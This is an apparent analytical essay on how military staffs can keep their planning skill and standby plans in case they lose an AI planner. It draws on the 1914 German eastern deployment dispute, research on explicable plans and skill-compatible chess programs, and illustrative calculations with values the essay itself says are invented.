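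A second staff could also get worse at planning in ways that are hard to see from outside. If the commander chooses the AI's plan forty times in a row, the best officers will look for a post where their work is used. Those who remain have to explain every difference between their plan and the AI's, which they can avoid by making their plan match. They might start by borrowing the AI's fuel estimate and eventually reword its plan instead of writing their own. The commander could slow this by occasionally using the human plan for an operation where either would work.

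A small cell of four full-time planners would take much less staff time, at 120 days of work over the campaign. They could not write full orders at the AI's pace, but they might sketch one course of action in half a day, with the main timings and supply figures. If the AI failed, the division would have four people who knew the situation and had their own view of what to do next. They could lead the other planners, who would be out of practice, but could not replace them for long.

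Each member of such a cell has to cover several fields, including some outside their own speciality. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes how the Marine Corps's Command and Staff College gave a few students a language model in four of the five planning exercises in its 2024–25 year. Students relied on it most outside their own specialities. An artillery officer, for example, was much keener to use it when the exercise made him a supply planner. In the largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields and often found that the model's answers added nothing. A four-person cell with no engineer would therefore probably ask the AI about bridges, and its plan would then contain any mistakes the AI made. The cell should have the right to call an engineer instead.

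In the same experiment, students used the model most during mission analysis and less in the later steps, and they often turned to one another instead. Chapa and Cantu regard this as a problem to solve, because they want staffs to get more out of AI. But it is reassuring for planners' ability to take over from AI, because it suggests that officers who have colleagues beside them will keep planning together if using the AI is optional. The evidence is limited to surveys and usage records from a small number of students, though, and they might have used a stronger model more.

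They recommend that planners compare their own analysis with the AI's at every step. This would take even fewer resources than a separate cell, because officers would do it as part of their normal work. But it does not produce a complete human plan, and an officer who has compared ten pieces of analysis may still not know how to combine them.

The least demanding full version of parallel planning has the existing staff make its own plan at intervals while the AI continues to run the campaign. If all fourteen planners did this for two days out of every ten, it would take 84 person-days and no new posts. Unlike a small cell or individual comparisons, it would exercise the whole team, including the handover between the two cells. It would not interrupt the use of the AI as a reversion drill would, so a division could do it during real operations.

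When officers plan only at intervals, their knowledge goes out of date in between. If the AI fails at a random moment, about five days will have passed on average since the staff last finished a plan. Commanders will also want to postpone these planning sessions when the fighting is heavy, although that is when an enemy is most likely to attack the network. A staff that has not followed events for eight days will be tempted to start from the AI's current plan and estimates, and so practise editing, which requires less skill than planning.

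A division could combine the small cell with planning at intervals for about 204 days of work, less than half of what a second staff would require. The cell would know the situation, and the rest of the planners would keep their skill. Officers could rotate through the cell every few weeks, with one or two changing at a time so that somebody always knew what had happened the week before. No published experiment has tested this combination, and the cell might need six people or the interval might need to be five days. Richards and Arrington's pilot would be a good way to test it.

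### Answering before the AI does

All of these arrangements depend on officers forming their own view before the AI's plan shapes it. Wilcox and Metcalf describe a War College game on 18 July 2025 in which one team did not do this. The team had Donovan on a classified network and asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players took thirty minutes to realise this and nearly lost the game because of the delay. Even then, one of them defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay."

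The organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the start because of what they had seen in earlier games. That period without AI was evidently not enough to protect the players. They might have caught the fault sooner if they had been required to first list what they would do and what resources it would take, since the two lists would not have matched. Wilcox and Metcalf likewise advise people to think about a problem before asking AI about it.

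In another exercise that month, Army strategists in training proposed an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so seeing an AI's answer does not always determine what people propose. But both the students and the AI left Taiwan out of their proposals because the scenario didn't mention it. Two plans can agree because both planners missed the same thing, and writing the human plan first would not have prevented that here.

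These are anecdotes about two groups, and neither game had a comparison group that answered before seeing the AI's answer. The War College could test this properly in the staff courses it already teaches. It could give every team an AI plan with a hidden fault, such as a brigade that runs out of fuel, and have a randomly chosen half write their own plan before seeing the AI's. Comparing the share of teams in each half that find the fault would show how much planning first helps, and timing them would show how much longer it takes.

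Meanwhile, a headquarters can use the method with little extra work. Before anyone opens the AI's plan, the officers write down on a single page where the main effort goes, what the reserve does, which assumptions matter most, and how much fuel and time their own plan needs. They then give the page to someone outside the team. If its fuel estimate differs from the AI's, someone has to find out why. Officers in a hurry may fill in the page without thinking, so the commander should occasionally ask one of them to defend it.

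Exercise organisers can also check for copying directly. They could put a distinctive but harmless error into the AI's estimates, such as a fuel depot that does not exist, and see whether it appears in the human plan. A plan without the error is the staff's own work, and the officers could start from it if the link failed, provided someone had kept it up to date.

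## Germany's discontinued eastern war plan, 1913 to 1914

Parallel planning keeps officers in practice, but if the AI's plan becomes unusable, they may still have to write most of a new one. A standby plan, made by people and kept ready, would save them time. Before the First World War, the German General Staff had such a plan for sending more than half of its army against Russia, but it stopped updating it in April 1913. Sixteen months later, the Kaiser wanted to send the army east, and the chief of the General Staff told him it was impossible. The case is only an analogy because no machine was involved, but these planners had lost none of their skill, which makes it easier to see what skill can do without a prepared plan.

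### What a deployment plan contained

Germany expected to fight France and Russia, which were allies, and its troops lived in garrisons all over the country. A deployment plan set out how each unit would reach the frontier after mobilisation: which army it would join, when its trains would run, where it would get off and which way it would march. Moving the troops required thousands of trains. The General Staff revised its plans every year, and each set was valid from 1 April to 31 March.

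Such a plan was hard to change. Suppose an army corps needs 140 trains and a railway line can take one every half hour, or 48 a day. The corps then fills the line for nearly three days. To send the corps to the other frontier instead, the planners have to find another line, delay the trains due to use it, and move the engines, coal and meals waiting along the first one.

*The Schlieffen Plan* (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, 2014) reproduces extracts from the deployment orders. In 1911–12 the staff had two main plans. The first, for a war against both France and Russia, sent 23 of the 26 regular army corps west and three east. The second, the large eastern deployment, was for a war in which France stayed neutral at first. It put 14 corps on the Russian border, in four armies, and left 12 for the west.

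The staff had also considered what to do if France changed its mind. In the 1912 version, most of the troops assigned to the west would wait in their garrisons, with trains ready, until the direction of a French attack was clear. Commanders were to avoid anything that France might take as a threat.

The eastern deployment would have been slow even with a full timetable, because the railways in the east could not carry so many troops at once. Some units would have had to get off their trains early and move into position later. In the 1911–12 orders, one of the four armies was not due to be ready to advance until the 23rd day of mobilisation.

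### Why the General Staff dropped the plan

Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff since 1906, had come to believe that France and Russia would mobilise together. The historian Annika Mombauer, in the volume by Ehlert and colleagues, says he therefore saw little point in preparing for a war in which France stayed neutral. The orders for 1913–14 give a similar reason, the mood of the French public.

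In September 1914, Georg von Waldersee, a senior officer who said he had helped to create the deployment plan, gave a further reason for dropping the eastern plan. According to Mombauer, he wrote that the staff had hoped to stop politicians from interfering at the last minute and spoiling the chance of a war in the west. If he was right, the staff dropped the eastern plan partly so that politicians could not use it. This is one officer's recollection, but he had no obvious reason to invent it.

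According to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, the decision in effect prevented Germany from fighting Russia without fighting France first. Under the new orders, the army meant for the east would go west if Russia stayed neutral, but there was no matching instruction for a neutral France. The list of documents for 1913–14 still includes a map called "East II", marked as a study, so the staff may have had a sketch of where the armies would assemble in the east, but it had no current orders for getting them there.

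### The evening of 1 August 1914

Germany ordered mobilisation at five in the afternoon on 1 August. In *Erinnerungen*, Moltke (1922) recalls that he was on his way back from the palace when a messenger recalled him. The German ambassador in London had reported that if Germany did not attack France, Britain would keep France out of the war. The Kaiser was delighted and said, in HistoryNet's translation, "We simply march the whole of our army to the east!"

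Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of an army of millions, which took a full year of hard work and could not be changed once settled. If the Kaiser insisted, he would have "a disorganized mob of armed men with no arrangements for supply". The Kaiser said that Moltke's uncle, the field marshal who had defeated France in 1870, would have given him a different answer.

Moltke eventually persuaded the Kaiser to let the western deployment go ahead, and told him that forces of any size could move east once it was complete. His better-known refusal therefore ruled out a change of direction at the start, but not a large transfer a few weeks later. The Kaiser's telegram to King George V, which the military history site Weapons and Warfare quotes, fits this account. The Kaiser wrote that mobilisation could not be reversed for "technical reasons", but that he would use his troops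 elsewhere if Britain guaranteed French neutrality.

The compromise had a serious flaw. The western plan sent a division into Luxembourg on the first day of mobilisation to secure its railways, and an attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège was to follow within days. France was very unlikely to stay neutral during these invasions. The chancellor saw the problem with Luxembourg, and the Kaiser ordered the division to stop. When Moltke protested that the army needed the railways there, the Kaiser told him to use others. Moltke went home in tears and refused to sign the written order. At eleven that night the Kaiser called him back and showed him a telegram in which King George said he knew of no such British guarantee. The Kaiser told Moltke he could now do as he liked, and the western plan went ahead without any attempt having been made to turn the army east.

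Moltke wrote this account in November 1914, when he was ill, had no notes and had lost his command after the defeat on the Marne. He warned that some details might be wrong and meant it only for his wife. She published it in 1922, six years after his death, to defend him against critics who blamed him for losing the war. He had little reason to mislead her about the railways, but he was explaining a painful quarrel to someone who would take his side. He also did not mention that the staff had kept an eastern plan until 1913.

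Historians disagree about who was responsible for leaving Germany with a single plan. Gerhard Ritter, writing in the 1950s, mainly blamed the political leaders, who had accepted the plan to attack through Belgium without properly discussing its consequences. Mombauer puts more of the blame on the generals, who in her view wanted a war soon. If she is right, Moltke may have called deploying the army to the east "impossible" partly because he did not want to do it.

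Moltke's own account gives this reading some support. He thought the British offer was absurd, because France was already mobilising and would attack Germany from behind. He asked for the French fortresses of Verdun and Toul as a guarantee, which France could hardly have accepted. He would therefore probably have opposed going east even with an up-to-date timetable, but having one would have made it much harder for him to tell the Kaiser that an eastern deployment was impossible.

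### Staabs's reply

In 1925 General Hermann von Staabs (often "Staab" in English), a former head of the General Staff's railway department, published a book on German deployment plans for a two-front war. According to Weapons and Warfare, he used tables and charts to show how Germany could have moved four armies from the west to the east.

Germany planned to have seven armies in the west. Under the 1913–14 orders, the four that Staabs proposed moving east would have contained 12 or 14 regular corps, depending on which four he chose. Added to the three corps already assigned to the east, they would have made a total of 15 or 17. The old eastern plan had provided for 14, so his proposal was only slightly larger than what the staff had once prepared.

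Staabs and Moltke were also answering different questions, so both could be right. The Kaiser had asked to send the whole army east, which neither of the eastern plans for 1910–12 had provided for, and Moltke said no. Staabs said that about half of it could have gone. If Moltke had wanted to help, he could have offered the Kaiser something like the old plan, with a strong force left behind to guard against France.

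Staabs may have been defending his old department, because Moltke's account, published three years earlier, had made the railway planners' work look too rigid to change. He was also an expert who had run the department while an eastern plan still existed. But by August 1914 he had left to command a division, and his successor, Wilhelm Groener, would have had to turn the trains round.

The main weakness of Staabs's argument is that he made it after the war. He could spend months on his charts, while Groener would have had days, with the telegraph lines full of mobilisation orders. A timetable from 1925 can show that the railways had enough capacity, but not that anyone could have written it, checked it and sent it to every station in time. Recent historians have argued mostly about the western plan and have not agreed on whether Staabs's figures are right.

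### The rail movements later in 1914

The army did move large forces by rail at short notice that year. In late August Moltke sent two corps and a cavalry division, about 47,000 men, from the west to East Prussia. They arrived too late for the battle of Tannenberg. In September the commanders in the east moved four corps from East Prussia to Silesia in about two weeks to form a new army. In November they moved much of that army back north by rail and attacked about a week after deciding to do so.

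The autumn moves make Staabs more believable but do not prove him right. Nobody had spent a year preparing them, so Moltke's year was clearly not the minimum for every large movement. Skilled railway staffs could plan the transfer of several corps in days. However, Staabs would have had to move at least three times as many corps as went to Silesia, while reservists all over Germany were travelling to their regiments. The troops who moved in the autumn already had their equipment and supplies, and mobilisation no longer filled the railways. The autumn moves also fit what Moltke had told the Kaiser about sending forces east once the first deployment was over.

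### Keeping a plan and keeping the skill to make one

The General Staff had given up its eastern plan, but its officers could still make one. They planned a huge deployment every year and had just finished the latest plan. In effect, Moltke and Staabs disagreed about how much of a missing plan these officers could replace, and how quickly.

Moltke's estimate of a year overstates how long a fallback plan would have taken. The staff normally needed a year to produce a polished plan for the whole army, but a fallback only has to be adequate. A rougher plan with fewer trains and longer gaps between them might have taken a week or two. But a rough railway plan can fail completely, since a few trains stuck at a junction can block everything behind them. The deadline was also very short. Most of the troop trains were not due to leave for several days, but the move into Luxembourg was due the next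 morning, and that alone could have ended any hope of French neutrality.

An old plan might have saved much of the work. The 1913–14 orders had the same number of regular corps, reserve corps and cavalry divisions as those for 1911–12. An eastern timetable sixteen months out of date would have contained mistakes, because garrisons, railways and Russian forces change, but Groener's officers could have corrected it instead of starting from scratch. It is not clear whether they still had one. A headquarters today that decides full upkeep of a standby plan is not worth the effort could still keep the last version, with its date and main assumptions written on the front.

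Skilled planners can deal with an event nobody foresaw, but they need time, and a standby plan saves that time only in the situation it was written for. A staff that can prepare only a little in advance should therefore prepare whatever takes longest to produce from nothing. For the Germans this was the train timetable, and for a modern division it might be the advance requests for outside support or the movement table for a river crossing.

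A division can change direction more easily than Moltke's army could in 1914, because it is far smaller and much of it moves in vehicles that can turn round at a crossroads. A headquarters that needs ships, tanker aircraft and permission to fly over other countries to bring forces across an ocean is closer to Moltke's position.

Moltke's staff understood the plan it was being asked to abandon, an advantage that users of an AI planner might lack. Its officers had timed the trains themselves. They knew which ones could wait and why the army needed the line through Luxembourg, so they could see at once what a change would disrupt and could have started on a new timetable that evening. If an AI has written a division's movement plan and the commander wants to send one brigade north instead of south, the staff first has to work out why the fuel trucks leave at three in the morning and whether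 another brigade is relying on them.

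## The cost of keeping plans that people can understand

An AI planner could choose plans that its staff can follow, check and carry on without the AI, but these will sometimes be worse than the best plans it can find. Researchers have measured this drop in quality for robots and chess programs, but apparently not for military plans. Whether an army should accept it depends largely on how likely its staffs are to lose the AI. If the risk is low, the AI's best plan is enough. If the risk is moderate, a standby plan is worth adding. An understandable plan is worth using from the start only if the risk is high.

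### Software that plans for what people expect

Subbarao Kambhampati, Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan and others at Arizona State University have studied why a machine's plans can look strange to people. They argue that the machine and the person have different models of the task, meaning different beliefs about the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires and achieves. The best plan in the machine's model may look wasteful or impossible in the person's. The software can choose an explicable plan, which is close to what the person expects. Or it can keep its own best plan and tell the person the facts that make it sensible, which the researchers call model reconciliation.

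*Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) defines an explicable plan as the one with the lowest sum of cost and distance from the expected plan. One of its measures of distance is 1 minus the fraction of the two plans' distinct actions that appear in both.

Suppose a staff expects a fuel convoy to load, take the north road, cross the bridge and unload. The AI has a recent report that the bridge is damaged, and it could send the convoy by the south road and a ferry instead. The two plans contain six different actions between them and share two (loading and unloading), so the distance between them is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. The table compares the ferry plan with two alternatives. Each plan's score is the hours it takes plus a weight times its distance from the expected plan, and the lowest score is best. The weight is the number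 of hours the staff would give up to get exactly the plan it expects instead of one with no actions in common.

| Plan | Hours | Distance | Score, weight 2 | Score, weight 5 | Score, weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South road, ferry | 6 | 0.67 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 19.3 |
| North road, ferry | 7 | 0.40 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| North road, repair bridge, cross it | 10 | 0.20 | 10.4 | 11.0 | 14.0 |

With a weight of 2, the AI takes the fastest route. With a weight of 5, it takes the familiar road, which is an hour slower. With a weight of 20, it spends four extra hours repairing a bridge it does not need, mainly because nobody has told the staff about the damage. Telling them would take much less time than the repair.

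*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes software that chooses between explaining its plan and adapting it to what people expect. The software minimises the number of facts it has to explain plus a constant times the extra work the plan requires. In the paper's example, a commander outside a damaged building directs a robot inside it, using a map from before the disaster. Rubble blocks the route that the commander expects. The robot can go through a gap where a wall has collapsed, which takes the least work but requires explaining three changes to the map. It can also clear the rubble from a more familiar corridor, which takes more work but requires only one explanation.

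### What the measurements found

In the rescue task, the robot's lowest-cost plans cost 5.5 units on average and needed 2.5 facts explained. Compromise plans cost 8.5 units and needed one fact explained, while fully explicable plans needed none but cost 16 units, nearly three times as much as the lowest-cost plans. The averages come from different sets of maps, so the comparison is rough. Taken at face value, they mean that a fully explicable plan is worth choosing only if explaining one fact counts as much as adding at least about 7.5 units to the plan's cost, which is more than the lowest-cost plan's total.

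In six of the 13 driving problems that Kulkarni's team tested, the explicable plan cost no more than the lowest-cost plan. Sometimes the car only had to signal before changing lanes instead of afterwards. The explicable plan cost more in the other seven driving problems and in all eight problems for a delivery robot, which made separate trips to avoid carrying a drink on the same tray as an electronic device.

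These results favour explaining over adapting for a staff that may lose its AI. An officer who has learned that the bridge is damaged still knows it after the link goes down, whereas a plan adapted to the officer's old map leaves the mistake uncorrected. But explanations take time to absorb, and a division's AI might have hundreds of facts to explain. In the rescue study, the 27 participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was the best one on their own map.

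The software also needs information about what people believe. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) objects that many of these methods assume this information is available, which is unrealistic when a person would have to describe an entire mental model to a robot. A headquarters is better placed because its estimates and orders record much of what the staff believes. However, the supply officer and the intelligence officer believe different things, and both may not have read the latest estimate. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) also assumes that people expect the best plan their own understanding allows, but tired officers may not have worked out what to expect.

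Related research studies legible plans, which let an observer guess the goal early. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) tested such plans on nine standard kinds of planning problem. When the software ignored plan length, the most legible plans were on average 2.09 times as long as the shortest plans and 54% more legible by the study's measure. A moderate penalty on length reduced these figures to 1.36 times and 16%. In a block-stacking problem, the legible plans were about six times as long as the shortest, so the average is a poor predictor for any particular task.

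Legibility in this sense is mostly a drawback in war, because a staff already knows its own goal and does not want the enemy to guess it. Explicable plans can have a similar problem, because an enemy who has studied an army's doctrine may expect the same plan as the army's own officers do. Explanations given inside the headquarters do not have this disadvantage.

Language models can also become less accurate when developers train them to give answers that a weaker system can check. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose using one model to find the most accurate answer it can and training another to put that answer into a checkable form without changing it. An AI planner built this way might explain its best plan clearly with little loss of accuracy. But officers may understand a plan and still be unable to run it. If the AI reschedules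 400 truck journeys every ten minutes, fourteen planners won't be able to do the same by hand, however well it explains the schedule.

### Chess programs built for a weaker successor

People can serve as a fallback only if they can take over the AI's plan. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested this requirement in chess. Each side had a strong program and a weak one that imitated human players from roughly the bottom fifth of an online chess site. Before each move, a coin toss decided which of that side's two programs would play it, and the two could not consult each other.

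The opposing team's strong program was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, the chess program that taught itself to play better than any human. The researchers built rival programs that took their weak partner into account. The best of these won 66.5% of the points against Leela's team, but 14% against Leela in ordinary chess without partners. Its design sacrificed some playing strength to reach positions that its weak partner could handle better than the opposing weak program could.

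The program's moves were only slightly weaker than Leela's. On average, each reduced its side's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. The program's weak partner lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's partner lost 4.21. Part of that difference arose because the program also set traps for the opposing weak player, so only some of it reflects help to its own partner.

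These tests used programs, not people, and the results did not hold for every partner. Programs designed for the usual weak partner lost when the researchers paired them with one of similar strength but a very different style. With imitations of 23 individual human players, the median score was only 53.3%. An AI planner might need to learn what its particular staff can do, and learn it again whenever officers change posts.

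### Three policies for a campaign

An army can respond to the risk of losing its AI in at least three ways. It can use the AI's best plan and hope the AI stays available. It can use that plan but also maintain a standby plan, perhaps written by a small cell of human planners. Or it can have the AI produce a plan that people can understand from the start, and accept that the plan will be somewhat worse.

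The values below are invented, on a scale where the AI's best plan is worth 100 if the staff keeps the AI to the end. If the staff loses the AI and has no fallback, the campaign is worth 30. A standby plan raises the 30 to 60 but costs 3 to maintain. An understandable plan is worth 85 whether or not the AI survives. If p is the chance of losing the AI during the campaign, the average values are:

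- AI plan only: 100(1 − p) + 30p = 100 − 70p
- AI plan and standby plan: 100(1 − p) + 60p − 3 = 97 − 40p
- understandable plan: 85

Preparing the standby plan subtracts 3 in every case and adds 30 when the staff needs it, so it is worthwhile once p exceeds 10%. The understandable plan becomes better than the standby plan once p exceeds 30%, because 97 − 40p then falls below 85. At a 20% risk, for example, the three policies are worth 86, 89 and 85.

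These risks are for a whole campaign, and a small daily risk adds up. A 1% chance of losing the AI each day becomes a chance of about 26% over thirty days, which is near the top of the standby plan's range. A daily chance of about one in 300 becomes 10%. Few commanders could say which daily figure is closer to the truth, so the thresholds are more useful for seeing which facts matter than for making a precise choice.

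The calculation also treats a campaign as a bet that an army repeats many times. A commander who has to win one battle may care more about the worst outcome, which is 30 with the AI plan alone, 57 with a standby plan and 85 with an understandable plan. For that commander, the understandable plan is attractive even when the risk is low. It may also have an advantage that the calculation omits, because officers who can follow a plan are more likely to notice that it is bad before the operation starts.

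### Changing the assumptions

The table shows how the thresholds move when one value changes and the others stay as they were.

| Change | Standby plan is best above | Understandable plan is best above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% |
| Standby plan worth 45, not 60 | 20% | 22% |
| Standby plan costs 6, not 3 | 20% | 22.5% |
| No fallback worth 10, not 30 | 6% | 30% |
| Understandable plan worth 70, not 85 | 10% | 67.5% |

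Skill decay lowers the value of the standby plan, because officers have to carry it out and adapt it when the enemy does something unexpected. If its value falls to 45, it is the best choice only in a narrow range of risk, and at 44 it is never the best choice. Understandable plans need skilled people too, so a loss of skill is not in itself a reason to use them. Suppose that, after losing the AI, the same staff could get only 70 out of an understandable plan. The standby plan is then best when the risk is between 20% and 30%. Below 20%, the army would do better with no fallback at all, so letting planners' skills decay makes it look more reasonable to keep neglecting them.

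An enemy who can choose when to jam the AI can make its loss both more likely and more damaging. Suppose the risk of losing the AI is 8%, based on peacetime reliability figures. The AI plan alone is then worth 94.4, slightly more than the 93.8 for a standby plan. But if the enemy attacks the link just as the division is crossing a river, the risk may be 20% and the outcome without a fallback may be worth only 10. In that case, the AI plan alone is worth 82 and the standby plan 89. A headquarters that based its choice on how often its servers crash in exercises would therefore tend to underinvest in a fallback.

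An understandable plan is harder to justify the more the AI's best plan outperforms it. If the understandable plan's value drops to 70, it is worth using only when the staff will probably lose access to the AI. The Air Force's tests do not establish how large this gap is, because they compared AI plans with human ones, and an AI could also write the understandable plan. The best way to measure the gap would be to have one AI write both its best plan and an understandable one for the same exercise, and have judges compare them.

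The risk also varies within a campaign. A division could use the AI's best plan while it is far from the enemy's jammers, then switch to a plan its officers can understand for the two days of a river crossing. It would accept a weaker plan only when the officers were most likely to have to take over. They would need time to study the new plan before the crossing began.

### Why a standby plan goes stale

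The standby plan is worth 60 only if it fits the situation when the staff needs it. A plan written before the campaign soon stops fitting, because carrying out the AI's plan moves forces and uses up supplies. Germany's eastern plan went out of date slowly because the country was at peace, but during a campaign a standby plan can become useless in days.

Suppose a division's standby plan has a brigade withdraw to a ridge. When officers write the plan, the brigade is 30 kilometres from the ridge and has enough fuel to travel 150. Over the next five days, the AI sends the brigade 90 kilometres further away. It is now 120 kilometres from the ridge with fuel for 60, which is not a problem if the AI's fuel convoy arrives that night. If jamming stops the convoy, the brigade cannot reach the ridge, even though nobody has changed the standby plan.

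Updating the plan helps only if the staff still have an adequate option. Hamade and colleagues point out that a strong chess program's moves can leave a weaker player in a position where a good move exists but the player cannot find it. An AI planner could put a staff in a similar position. One remedy is to let the AI choose any plan that keeps the standby plan possible. In the example, the AI would have to refuel the brigade earlier or stop it after 60 kilometres, where the brigade would be 90 kilometres from the ridge with fuel for 90. This would usually weaken the plan less than making all of it understandable, because the AI could choose freely within that limit.

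The officers still have to keep the standby plan up to date. Updating it continuously keeps it most current but takes up planners' time all day. It also makes the plan hard to use, because the brigades need to know it too and cannot rehearse a plan that changes every hour. Updating it at set points gives everyone a stable version, but that version becomes increasingly outdated until the next update.

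Suppose, again with invented values, that a fresh standby plan is worth 60 points and loses 5 a day, so that after six days it is no better than having no fallback. Each update subtracts 0.2 points, and the risk of losing the AI during a thirty-day campaign is 20%.

| Update | Total cost | Average value if the AI is lost | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 6 | 57.5 | 85.5 |
| Every 2 days | 3 | 55 | 88 |
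| Every 3 days | 2 | 52.5 | 88.5 |
| Every 6 days | 1 | 45 | 88 |

Daily updates take so much work here that the division would do slightly better with no standby plan, at 86. Any interval from two to six days gives about the same result. If the enemy always struck just before an update, when the plan was oldest, updating every two or three days would be best, at 87, and the result for updating every six days would fall to 85. Continuous updating makes sense only if updates take much less work or plans go out of date much faster than they do here.

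A standby plan may stay usable for a week while a division holds its ground, then become useless as soon as the first brigade crosses a river. The staff should update it before any move that is hard to reverse, such as a crossing, the relocation of a fuel depot or the commitment of the reserve, and at least every three days or so in quiet periods. Between updates, one officer could keep a handwritten page of where each unit is, how much fuel it has and which requests for outside support are still open. The staff could compare this page with the plan to see quickly how far the plan was out of date.

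### Whether people can learn what the machine knows

What officers can understand may not be fixed. If they could learn how the AI arrives at its plans, its best plans would become easier to follow, and militaries would give up less by choosing plans that officers understand. The strongest evidence that this is possible comes from chess. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev et al., 2025) describes extracting ideas from AlphaZero and teaching them to four grandmasters, all former or current world champions.

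The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal calculations that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. To test whether each pattern, or concept, could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. This test alone removed 97.6% of the concepts. They also required each concept to fit AlphaZero's own games better than games between people.

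Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, but without names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. In one puzzle, a grandmaster immediately put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen four moves later.

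All four grandmasters improved. One solved none of 12 puzzles before the teaching and five after it. The others went from four to seven, from three to five, and from six of 16 to seven of 15. Together they went from solving 25% of the puzzles to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

This is impressive for so little teaching, but the study tested only four grandmasters and had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so the second set may just have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for stranger moves, though the researchers think this is less likely with such experienced players. The study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, and did not test whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

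*AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research finding that human players of the board game Go have also improved since a program defeated their champion in 2016. But Go players study with the program and then have to play without it, which gives them a reason to learn and a regular test. An officer who approves an AI's plans has neither unless the headquarters provides them.

Some of what a machine has learned may be hard to teach to people anyway. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different program that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early stages of its processing. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the later stages, which contribute most to the program's strength. People might still learn to use what the later stages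 compute, but they could not rely on their existing ideas to describe it.

If teaching raised the value of an understandable plan from 85 to 92, that plan would become the best choice above a risk of 12.5% instead of 30%. An army could test whether such a gain is realistic by repeating the grandmaster experiment with planning officers. Between two sets of problems, half the officers would study the AI's plans and half would study ordinary ones. The judges would not know which group had written which answer. Planning would be harder to teach than chess, because chess has fixed rules and a program can supply any number of examples with reliable answers. A new version of the AI might also plan differently from the one the officers had studied.

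Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because they suspected that only experts at the limit of human knowledge could learn these concepts. If planning is similar, the officers who could learn the most from an AI planner are those who already plan well without it.
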